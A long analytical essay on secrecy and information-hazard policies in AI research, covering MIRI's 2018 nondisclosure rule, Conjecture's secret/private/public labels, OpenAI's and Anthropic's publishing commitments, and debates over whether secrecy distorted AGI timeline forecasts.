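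Counting from the date OpenAI published or announced each model also understates how far behind its rivals were. OpenAI had GPT-3 for about seven months before publishing the paper, if Cottier is right about when training finished, and it must have had o1 for some time before announcing it.

The main limitation is that these measurements show how fast rivals caught up, but not how much the disclosure helped them. The four months between o1 and R1 are consistent with OpenAI's graphs having saved DeepSeek a year or no time. To estimate the time saved, one would need to know what DeepSeek had planned before September 2024. Cottier lacked the same kind of information about DeepMind and Google.

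The effect of sharing a model's output is easier to measure because researchers can test it directly. DeepSeek released R1's weights and used 800,000 examples generated with R1 to train smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these examples solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, while a similar model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone solved 47%. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which made this kind of copying harder and may have protected some of OpenAI's lead, though DeepSeek still matched o1.

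## What do written nondisclosure policies require?

OpenAI explained only some of its reasons for withholding details of o1, but a few organisations have published their rules for keeping research secret and the reasons for them. These rules mainly cover each organisation's own unpublished results. They did not stop anybody from saying that scaling works or that AGI is near, and the people who wrote them often discussed short timelines in the same documents.

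### MIRI's rule and the reasons for it

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI had vetted some of its work informally before the 2018 rule. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and it involved no practical engineering. Informal vetting could hold back a result if someone worried it was dangerous, whereas the 2018 rule kept results private even if nobody was worried, until somebody made a case for releasing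 them.

The rule mainly affected a programme that MIRI began in 2017 to find new foundations for AI, designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the resulting systems. These would replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, infinity confused mathematicians in 1700, but a student today can learn concepts that resolve the confusion.

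MIRI's rule covered its own results and did not ban discussion of scaling or timelines. Soares wrote in the announcement that many people at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress in machine learning, and that many thought short timelines were at least plausible.

His reason most closely tied to information hazards was that insights into alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, might also help people build more powerful AI. He illustrated this possibility with two pieces of mathematics.

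One was interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers, which introduces small errors into their calculations. A program that uses interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number. If a number lies between 1.99 and 2.01, the program can calculate that its square root lies between about 1.41 and 1.42. The programmer gets a guarantee about the size of the error, but the calculation doesn't run any faster. If discoveries about alignment are like this, they make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

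The other was probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. It does not by itself enable anyone to write a program that recognises cats, and an engineer can build one without thinking much about probability. An alignment theory like this might lead others to more powerful AI years later, through steps that MIRI could not foresee. Soares thought this quite plausible, though he did not say how likely, and concluded that MIRI should be prepared to delay publication for a very long time.

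He added that the worry matters less if AGI is near, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people build it. Short timelines therefore weakened this argument for secrecy, whereas in the 2020 debate about GPT-3 they strengthened the argument for keeping quiet about scaling. The effects differed because a deep theory may take many years to produce better AI, while a company that comes to believe in scaling can start buying chips. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

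Soares's other reasons would apply even to harmless research. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time that its researchers could spend developing better ones. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed their content into a few equations.

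Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. Researchers tended to flinch away from ideas they knew might prove dangerous. When MIRI held retreats at which everyone understood that nothing would leave the room without a long approval process, participants reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Under the new rule, a researcher could tell colleagues about an idea first and let MIRI worry about its dangers later. The evidence for this benefit comes from people who already liked the arrangement, and the retreats may have helped partly by removing ordinary interruptions. Still, the argument is unusual, because most critics of secrecy assume that it slows research down.

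### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five disadvantages:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them by working with them.
- Outside researchers would lose insights that could have sped up their work.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support.
- Keeping research private would bring social and logistical burdens.

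Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the rule years earlier. By 2018 MIRI was less short of money and had decided that other groups were better placed to do outreach. It planned to work hard to offset the damage to recruitment. Soares was not very worried about depriving outsiders of MIRI's research, since most people he met either misunderstood its papers or had no use for them.

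In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said it was useful for an AI organisation to try nondisclosure, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

### What became of the secret research

The programme was not MIRI's main focus for long. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. It had moved too slowly, given when AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to new experiments.

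There was little sign of some of the problems Soares had feared. At the end of 2017 MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, and by the end of that period it had a net gain of eight, with a ninth about to join. This is only a partial test, because the nondisclosure policy was in force for about half of that time. MIRI also continued to attract funding, receiving $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors in 2020. It held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because this support was so strong.

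The main benefit was also hard to see. Soares had expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly, but slow progress was part of the reason he gave up on the programme. Secrecy may not have been to blame, since ambitious research often fails and nobody knows how the same people would have done if they had worked openly.

Secrecy did limit what other researchers could learn from the failure. MIRI announced that the approach had not worked but described it only in general terms, as an attempt to build alignable AI without relying on gradient descent. The data for the community that Clark mentioned was therefore limited to MIRI's own brief assessment. Another group with a similar idea would not have known which versions to avoid. Soares had acknowledged in 2018 that delay could lead people to duplicate one another's work.

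In 2020 MIRI also kept most of its other research nondisclosed by default, though it had published some theoretical work, such as Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a new mathematical way to describe agents. It warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it continued to support the 2017 programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, before turning to policy and public communication.

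### How Conjecture labels a secret

MIRI published a principle and its reasons, but few details of how it applied the principle in practice. Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded in late 2021, published a procedure in July 2022. Leahy had come from EleutherAI, an open volunteer community where he had found it hard to contain dangerous information. He wanted secrecy to be the default because keeping information secret leaves the option to publish it later, and publication can't be undone.

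Conjecture's policy covered only information that could directly speed up progress towards AGI, not embarrassing or commercially awkward facts. The company also discussed timelines, writing in its introduction to the policy that AGI was "not many years off" and that others were racing towards it.

Conjecture's policy labels each project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project is open to one or more groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another safety organisation, and a public project is open to anybody. Conjecture preferred to label whole projects or code repositories rather than single ideas, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than many.

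Conjecture's policy requires every secret or private project to have an access document listing who knows about it and which facts they may discuss more widely. Conjecture admitted that such a list was itself a small security risk. An "infohazard coordinator", initially Leahy, knows about every secret and private project and settles doubtful cases. Staff on a secret project may tell their colleagues that they work on one, but nothing more.

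The company gave a calculation to explain why it kept secrets even from its own employees. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that every one of them does is:

0.95^30 ≈ 21%

If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 74%. The reasoning is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, except that people here may leak by accident. If only five people know a particular secret, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, it stays safe about 77% of the time. If the secrets are divided up so that each of the 30 people knows only some of them, the chance that nobody leaks anything is still 21% at 95% each, but a typical leak reveals one project instead of all of them. A leak by the coordinator, who knows everything, could still reveal every project.

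Under Conjecture's policy, staff should also share secrets aloud rather than in writing, and remember that an online document may preserve deleted text in its history. They should not confide in romantic partners, because all their colleagues would then have to trust those partners too. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, even a senior executive, but Conjecture promised leniency for honest mistakes so that people would report them quickly.

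Conjecture also recognised that secrecy could make its employees lonely. Many of them were young immigrants who socialised mostly with one another and talked mostly about work. An isolated or stressed person is more likely to reveal a secret by accident, so the company considered not assigning anyone only to secret projects. It also considered giving some teams a trusted confidant who would know the outline of the project but not how it worked.

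### One idea under the policy

Suppose Dana, a fictional Conjecture employee, is working on a public project about how neural networks develop internal structure. Dana notices that parts of a network settle early in training and suspects that a developer could stop updating them, which might cut the cost of training by a fifth. The idea came from trying to understand networks, but it resembles the new training techniques on Conjecture's list of presumed hazards.

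Dana should treat the idea as dangerous until someone has checked it, so the next step is to talk privately with the project's leader or with Leahy. They discuss what the idea covers, whether anyone has written it down, who knows about it and who needs to know. Anyone may ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. They set up a separate secret project, and its access document lists Dana, three colleagues and Leahy.

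A few weeks later, at an informal gathering, a researcher from another organisation describes a similar idea. Dana would love to compare notes and may never meet this person again. The policy allows Dana to listen and find out how far the other researcher has got, but not to discuss the secret project. If Dana wants the team to recruit this researcher, every team member must have a chance to object. Leahy settles any disagreement, and can refuse even if everyone else agrees. Conjecture intended this process to take time, and a chance meeting doesn't exempt Dana from it.

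The team's experiments then show that the trick saves nothing on large networks, but that the pattern Dana noticed helps detect when a network acquires a new ability. The team wants to publish this. Leahy and all four members must agree to change the label from secret to private. To make the project public, every member must agree again, and so must a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. If the trick had worked, the project would probably have remained secret, and Leahy might have made the original public project secret as well. Conjecture advised making public projects secret rarely and carefully, because people may notice when one disappears.

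Under these rules, making something secret is much easier than making it public. In the earlier model of independent errors, each person had a 16% chance of misjudging a disclosure. If five such people must all agree, they would approve a harmful disclosure only about once in 10,000 cases, but a useful one only about 42% of the time, even before outside reviewers have seen it. Dana's team can discuss the decision, which should improve these odds. Conjecture chose to be cautious because it thought a leak could be catastrophic, but rules like these will keep many harmless ideas secret.

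The outside reviewers were supposed to check Conjecture's judgement. When Conjecture announced the policy, it was still approaching candidates and gave Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another version of the same rules, also requires a strong majority but does not name the people who would vote, so readers cannot tell how independent the check would be.

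### Judging a company that keeps secrets

In a 2023 critique of Conjecture, two anonymous reviewers described its policy as a fairly standard way to divide up sensitive research, similar to practice in hedge funds and classified government work. They thought it might do some good, but worried about how much power it gave Leahy. He was the only person who could see everything, so other employees might not know enough to tell whether the company was making AI more dangerous. As far as the reviewers knew, Leahy or a majority of the owners could also abandon the policy at any time.

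Secrecy also made Conjecture's research harder to judge. By then its main project was "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build limited AI systems that reason in humanlike ways. Conjecture withheld details of the plan because of its nondisclosure policy. The reviewers doubted that such an ambitious project could succeed, but they could not examine how Conjecture planned to carry it out. They suggested that it publish more detail or, if it had specific hazards in mind, show the plan to a few trusted researchers.

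Conjecture called the critique a hit piece. It agreed that its published research had been weak, but said that in 2022 it had discussed its strategy with potential funders more thoroughly than almost any other AI safety organisation. Both sides could be right, since a company can be open with funders and closed to everyone else. Researchers deciding whether to work there, or officials deciding whether to trust its advice, would still have had to rely mostly on the published work.

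Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules, which would let them exchange secrets with more confidence. It later reported that many had supported the policy in conversation but none had publicly committed to one like it.

### Looser commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies with the largest models made much vaguer promises. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" in the future and make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important. The Charter does not specify what would trigger the change or who would decide. Later that year, Clark told Axios that OpenAI was still in the early stages of putting the policy into practice.

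The prediction came true, though not only for the stated reasons. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, its training method and the amount of computing power used, all of which the GPT-3 paper had included. The report gave both competition and safety as reasons. When publishing less also protects a company's business, the company can easily keep a promise to do so.

AI companies can have good commercial reasons not to publish their research, even if they don't fear AGI. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a study of 317 private AI companies that had each been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had led five or more papers. The study understates what companies disclose because it did not count blog posts and technical reports, which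 many now use to announce their results. One researcher told the newspaper that a drug company can patent what it publishes, while an AI company often gains little from publishing. Another pointed to Google, which published the basic design of today's language models in 2017 and patented parts of it, but nobody paid Google to use it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more specific about which research it would withhold. Its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, divides the company's work into three categories. "Capabilities" research makes AI better at tasks in general, for example by training models more efficiently. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish this research because it didn't want to speed up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests how well those methods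 work.

Anthropic also promised to be careful about demonstrations, even when it published nothing. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. GPT-3 had impressed many people only after they could try it, so delaying a release may do more to slow rivals than leaving details out of a paper. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum copy of the statement, objected that Claude still seemed to have been ahead of other public models when it came out, and feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up AI by racing each other.

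The boundaries between Anthropic's categories are also debatable. One of its alignment methods was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. This makes a model better behaved but also much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers often argued about whether the method "really" counted as safety research, but maintained that it did. Dana's discovery would be just as hard to classify, since it began as an attempt to understand networks and became a way to train them more cheaply.

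Like MIRI and Conjecture, Anthropic discussed scaling openly but kept its methods private. In the same statement, it suggested that the computing power used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold in five years. It put the chance of AI reaching broadly human level within a decade at more than 10%, and noted that the underlying facts were available to anyone.

### The appeal to stop publishing

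A 2024 forum post went much further and asked people to stop publishing ideas, insights or research about AI, including most work meant to make it safer. The author argued that more people are trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) than to align it, and that the builders have far more money, so most research that helps people understand or control AI will help the builders more. In the author's view, people should judge an idea by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities, because what matters is which finishes first.

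Like Bostrom, the author thought that drawing attention to an idea could do harm even if the idea was already public, and added that labelling it dangerous would not help. The author still approved of posts that might teach people to reason better or persuade them to stop building more powerful AI.

The test is reasonable, but the author gave little evidence for how most research would fare under it. A paper that saved alignment researchers six months and the builders one month would be worth publishing, at least if the six months came from the part of the work that was holding alignment up. The author suspected that such papers are rare, partly because people who take alignment seriously may already have more of the ideas they need. MIRI's experience suggests otherwise, since its researchers took alignment as seriously as anyone, discussed it privately for years, and still ended up searching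 for a new approach.

The appeal was also hard to follow. The author wanted trusted alignment researchers to exchange ideas in private, but admitted that no infrastructure existed for this, and asked people to keep their ideas to themselves until it did. The author advised anyone who found that too difficult to stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game. A new researcher with no trusted contacts would have had no way to discover that an idea was wrong, or to earn trust by showing that it was good. The appeal did not become a general norm, and safety researchers have continued to publish.

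### Do the policies define what is dangerous?

One reader of Conjecture's policy complained that it described a process but, apart from its five examples, did not help anyone decide whether an idea was hazardous. The reader wondered whether Conjecture had left this to the coordinator's judgement or was keeping a fuller set of criteria secret.

The complaint applies to the other policies as well:

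| Policy | What stays private | Stated ground for release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Most results | Usually a specific safety benefit | MIRI |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Unspecified | Unspecified | OpenAI |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Projects that might conceivably advance capabilities | None beyond the required agreement | Project members, then outside reviewers |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Most capabilities research | Unspecified | Anthropic |
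| The 2024 appeal | Nearly all ideas about AI | Helps alignment more than capabilities | Each author |

MIRI could operate without a definition of danger because it kept most results private whether or not they were dangerous. Conjecture had more need of a definition because its staff had to choose a label for each project. Under the policy's example scenarios, employees should assume an idea is risky if its effect on capabilities is unknown. They may discuss an idea openly if it has only a small chance of improving capabilities and would help alignment. But the policy does not specify how small the chance must be, so two careful employees could treat the same idea differently.

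There are good reasons not to write a complete list of dangerous research directions. Nobody can reliably predict where a new insight will lead, which was Soares's point about probability theory. A detailed list would also help someone looking for promising directions. Conjecture knew its guidance was thin and planned to write better guidelines for choosing labels after trying the policy for some months.

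*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a more recent proposal, starts from the evidence readers need to assess a safety claim. It sets out four levels of disclosure so that researchers can share that evidence without revealing everything about a model's capabilities. A laboratory might, for instance, publish its test results and analysis methods but withhold the model. The requirements are strictest for claims that will influence decisions about deployment or government policy, and lighter for exploratory work. This would make it easier to judge an organisation that keeps secrets. But the proposal describes information hazards in terms of misuse, so it is unclear whether a cheaper way to train models, such as Dana's, would count as one.

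A company can write useful criteria without naming any secret technique. It could ask whether an idea would cut the cost of training by more than 10%, whether a competent rival would probably find it within a year, and whether safety researchers could use it without also making models more powerful. A competitor would learn almost nothing from these questions, and Dana could have tried to answer them before talking to Leahy.

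## Did secrecy damage the field's thinking?

Clearer criteria would help an organisation decide what to keep secret, but outsiders still couldn't check what it withheld. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, made this complaint in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She thought that people had incentives to exaggerate how soon AGI would arrive, and that secrecy protected the exaggeration from criticism.

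### Taylor's complaint and the replies

Taylor described conversations in which people told her that someone else, such as DeepMind or China, would soon build AGI, so "we" had to build it first and make it safe. They said "we" also had to discuss strategy in private, so that nobody else got the wrong ideas. A donor who hears this cannot tell a real discovery from a mistake or a sales pitch. Taylor accepted that people often have good reasons to hide specific technical details of a dangerous technology. But she thought hiding strategy was unwise, because people do stupid things when their strategic beliefs are bad.

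Several readers disputed the claim that the pressure favoured short timelines. One knew many people who expected AGI soon, mostly at nonprofits rather than businesses with something to sell, and thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. Another pointed out that prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had publicly said AGI was far off. The same reader thought people who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding saw long timelines as the scientifically respectable position.

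The main defence of secrecy came from a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, the same participant who used the Space Shuttle to argue that a strategy can reveal technical facts. If someone expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would fit together well, the employee argued, explaining that forecast may lead a reader to combine them. The employee admitted that secrecy has a drawback, since the forecaster might not learn that somebody had already tried the combination and failed. But private discussion could also reveal this, and the employee was not sure that public discussion would be much better at it.

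Taylor replied that someone whose reason was too dangerous to share could at least argue, in the abstract or from historical cases, that the topic was dangerous. She would not believe anyone who refused to do even that. Another reader, with no connection to MIRI, thought this was unfair to honest researchers, who would have to reveal something harmful or lose their reputations. The reader also thought researchers might start to avoid work that could leave them with something they couldn't safely explain.

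Some reasons are hazardous to state, but outsiders can't distinguish them from bad reasons while they stay secret. Secrecy therefore certainly prevented outsiders from checking the reasoning. It may also have led someone at MIRI to a false conclusion about timelines, but nobody in the debate produced an example.

### When people who agree stay silent

Taylor said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if the technical arguments for short timelines had convinced her. The MIRI employee suspected that people who doubt AGI is near generally feel free to explain why, while people who expect it soon feel obliged to keep quiet. The employee compared this to a debate about biological weapons. If someone writes that such weapons are too hard to use to be worth worrying about, an expert who knows otherwise will not reply by posting instructions.

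Suppose 100 people have studied when AGI will arrive, and half of them expect it soon. If 20% of that half speak publicly and 60% of the other half do, readers will see 10 people who expect AGI soon and 30 who don't. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many people on each side were keeping quiet, but they usually don't. The norm would then lead the public to underestimate how many informed people expect AGI soon, even if everyone who spoke was honest.

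The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured these proportions for AI, so the size of its effect is conjecture. Commercial hype would also push the other way.

In 2025 a commenter on Taylor's essay returned to admit having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The commenter now thought that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it, though "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what they were promoting. This error is poor evidence against secrecy, because the commenter did not blame missing arguments and much of the evidence for scaling was already public in 2019. It is better evidence against judging a forecast mainly by the forecasters' motives.

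### Yudkowsky's dilemma

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did, debated the development of AGI in a long written conversation moderated by Nate Soares. One subject was Cotra's forecast, which estimated the computing power that AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. Yudkowsky thought this comparison was worthless because he had specific ideas about how people might reach AGI by some route other than enlarging existing networks, but he did not want to disclose those ideas.

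Yudkowsky tried to argue without them. He thought that learning almost any specific fact about how AGI would use computation would make people lose confidence in the comparison with brains. People who know how bodies and computers use energy, for instance, can see that the two amounts have little to do with each other. Ngo answered that learning more about how humans overtook chimpanzees had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position.

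Yudkowsky then offered one specific argument, that developers can run more and more of an AI, which nobody can do with a human brain. Ngo found this less convincing after looking into the details, because in 2021 it was hard to improve a trained network's answers by giving it more computing power as it ran. Soares then observed that Ngo was asking Yudkowsky to either clarify his general claim or back down from it.

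Yudkowsky replied that stating a true theory of how AGI will gain its abilities would be "a disservice to Earth", while a false theory cannot support a sound argument. Anyone who accepts both claims can never use such a theory to persuade others. Yudkowsky hoped to get around this with more abstract arguments, such as the claim that complicated histories usually contain sudden thresholds. Ngo replied with another abstract argument, that people will fill in for whatever AI cannot yet do, which should smooth out its effects.

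The dilemma is too strict, because people rarely know whether a theory is true. Suppose that publishing a true theory does 10 units of harm, and that having others check it is worth 3 units whether it is true or false. A researcher who thinks the theory is 20% likely to be true expects 2 units of harm and should publish, while one who thinks it is 60% likely expects 6 and should not. Publishing a true theory may also do little harm if it is too vague to help AI developers or they already know it.

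But under this repair, researchers would publish only the theories they doubted, so the arguments that most influenced them would get the least criticism. Ngo could only take Yudkowsky's hidden reasons on trust or ignore them. Their conversation shows that Yudkowsky withheld his evidence, but no one can say whether hearing it would have changed Ngo's mind.

The part of his argument that Yudkowsky made public has since become easier to assess. He predicted that network designs that struggled to use more computing power would probably need better replacements before AGI. Three years later, OpenAI's o1 gave better answers when it reasoned for longer. Ngo had been right about the systems of 2021, but his objection did not hold for long. Readers cannot make the same comparison for the ideas Yudkowsky kept to himself.

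### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Four years later the field was still arguing about what some of its most influential members had believed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra worked, and effective altruists at Oxford had expected AGI much too late and put the chance of disaster much too low, and that these beliefs had controlled funding. His examples were Cotra's report, which gave a median date of around 2050, and a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, which put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him in person that the views in these two reports would decide whether MIRI got money.

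Yudkowsky asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing that someone with shorter timelines, or a higher estimate of the risk, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that people had tolerated dissent in private would not satisfy him.

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong described a private talk in 2018. The hosts were about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would lead other actors to conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was very risky. The commenter thought this secrecy had been a significant part of how Open Philanthropy formed and signalled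 its beliefs.

The hosts' fear was reasonable, but the story is weak evidence. It is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier, told without names or details because that person still felt bound by the promise of confidentiality. William MacAskill, one of the Oxford effective altruists Yudkowsky had in mind, remembered that in 2017 several close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. His recollection supports the story's claim about beliefs but not its claim about secrecy.

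Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, had actual figures. In 2017 he had asked staff at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date. None of them saw the others' curves during the exercise. The dates by which they thought AGI was at least 50% likely were:

2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079

The middle of this range is 2034, about 16 years earlier than the median Cotra shared in 2020. So at least one influential group had much shorter timelines than the best-known public forecast, and Yudkowsky, who had followed the subject for decades, did not know it. Ord did not explain why he had not published the figures before, and the reason may simply have been that the exercise was informal.

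### The other side's account

Some who replied accepted part of Yudkowsky's description. A researcher who had worked at a university centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that a median of about 30 years until AGI and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarized its views around 2020. But the researcher doubted that these beliefs much affected grants for technical work. If AGI might come in 10 years or in 40, a funder can reasonably concentrate on the earlier date, because it is easier to see what would help in that case.

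Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, gave a similar account. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036 and at 50% by 2060. Transformative AI meant AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought 10% was plenty to justify urgent action, and said he had spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. By the end of 2025 he had raised his estimate to above 50% by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad, but denied that this made his decisions bad.

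Another participant estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky attributed to the organization. Nobody backed this with a breakdown of grants, and several of the defenders were describing their own work or that of colleagues. MIRI's accounts offer some support, since Open Philanthropy was still a major donor in 2020 despite their disagreements. On the other side, a participant cited a report on an earlier grant to MIRI and said Open Philanthropy had considered amounts between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chosen the lowest because of the signal a larger one would send.

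The researcher from the university centre also described secrecy that was meant to protect people's thinking. Someone at Open Philanthropy declined to tell the researcher what they believed about a question, for fear that grantees would adopt the funder's opinions. The researcher found this frustrating. Declining to answer may have kept some grantees more independent, but those who wanted to please the funder could still guess its views from its published reports.

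The same researcher said a cynic might suspect Open Philanthropy of holding back evidence for short timelines until ChatGPT made them respectable, but did not believe this. Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI might improve, which implied shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out about two months after ChatGPT. A person who helped build the report's model said the basic argument had been in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting criticism and checking the results, and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT's release. Slow review therefore explains the delay better than suppression does. Readers still had to wait more than a year for an argument that might have changed their plans.

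Yudkowsky did not attribute the long timelines to information hazards. He thought the staff were earnest people who had underestimated how hard it is to keep their beliefs from drifting towards what pleases funders and friends. If he is right, the cause was social pressure, and a rule in favour of openness might not have removed it.

Forecasters outside this circle made worse mistakes. One participant recalled that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, predicted that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million and that the record would reach only $100 million by 2030. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted runs costing $1 billion in 2025. Since the outsiders underestimated AI spending so badly, secrecy among safety researchers is not needed to explain why other people did too. More public argument might still have helped everyone.

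### What open forecasts made possible

The best evidence for openness in this dispute is how Daniel Kokotajlo used Cotra's report. Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, changed each number he thought was wrong in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He still regards his later work as building on hers. Yudkowsky objected that a method that can produce either 2030 or 2050 must depend on what its user already believes. Kokotajlo replied that he remembered the model changing his intuitions. On either view, Kokotajlo could say exactly which of Cotra's assumptions he rejected because she had published them.

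Yudkowsky's own forecast was much harder to assess. He had publicly attacked Cotra's method but never published a full forecast. One participant tried to reconstruct it from a 2017 bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and a 2022 tweet about whether newly conceived children would live to see kindergarten. Both were partly jokes. Karnofsky said very few people he knew of had contradicted his own dates with statements that were comparably specific and more accurate, and that Yudkowsky's statements tended to be vague.

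Yudkowsky answered that "I don't know" is better than a detailed wrong answer. He had long told people to stop swapping timelines, which he compared to astrological signs, so his reticence about dates was at least partly a matter of taste and method. That reticence means nobody can now score his forecasting fairly.

### Secrecy inside MIRI

In 2021 Taylor published a second essay, about her time at MIRI and in the community around it. She wrote that MIRI told her and other researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. She was describing a period before MIRI announced its general nondisclosure rule in 2018.

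One commenter thought this was self-defeating, because people who understood the danger needed to talk freely to one another to have any advantage over everyone else. Another replied that armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary companies restrict sensitive information to people who need it, because even trustworthy employees sometimes make mistakes. A third suggested that an organisation should set up such rules early, since it may be too late once it has a dangerous secret.

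Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood him in several conversations. His examples concerned a plan of his and some of Yudkowsky's tweets, not the rule against asking about projects. The evidence for that rule is therefore a first-hand account that he did not dispute there. The rule's effect on MIRI's research is much less certain. Soares had argued in 2018 that secrecy let researchers share risky ideas with colleagues before worrying about the consequences. They could hardly do that under the arrangement Taylor described, but nobody has compared MIRI's work with and without it.

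The essay also described severe mental health problems, and much of the later argument was about their cause. The blogger Scott Alexander attributed them to the influence of another person, whom Taylor had left out. Taylor wrote *Occupational Infohazards* partly in response. By then, readers' votes had lowered her essay's score from above 200 to 61, while Alexander's comment stood at 382. The votes show that readers found the omission important, but they cannot establish what made someone ill, and the dispute leaves the question about research open.

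### Did safety researchers fall behind?

Another criticism is that strict secrecy slows safety research but not capabilities research. Capabilities researchers have long built on each other's published work, and they get quick feedback because they can measure whether a model has improved. Safety researchers are fewer and have weaker feedback. If they also hide their results from one another, they lose the ability to build on each other's work, one of the few advantages they could share with capabilities researchers.

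The AI researcher who made this argument most fully thought that secrecy norms wrongly assumed that lone geniuses solve scientific problems. Most fields advance through many people who extend each other's work, and nobody can identify all the important contributors in advance. Einstein was a patent clerk in 1905, and he could not have made his discoveries if physicists had shared their theories only among professors at a few elite universities. Letting a small trusted group see everything would not solve this, because the group would be overloaded and would probably not produce most of the necessary ideas itself.

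Thane Ruthenis's side of the debate reasonably answered that ideas differ enormously in importance. A few compact insights can open up a field, and many people can then work out the consequences. If someone finds such an insight about AI capabilities, keeping it secret could matter a great deal, even though most science is collaborative. The test case was Claude Shannon's theory of information. Engineers had assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of channel, and Shannon showed that a single quantity, measured in bits, describes how much any channel can carry. Ruthenis's side thought nobody else had been close to this. A sceptic asked which practical technology would have come at least five years later without Shannon, and suspected that others would soon have met the same problems.

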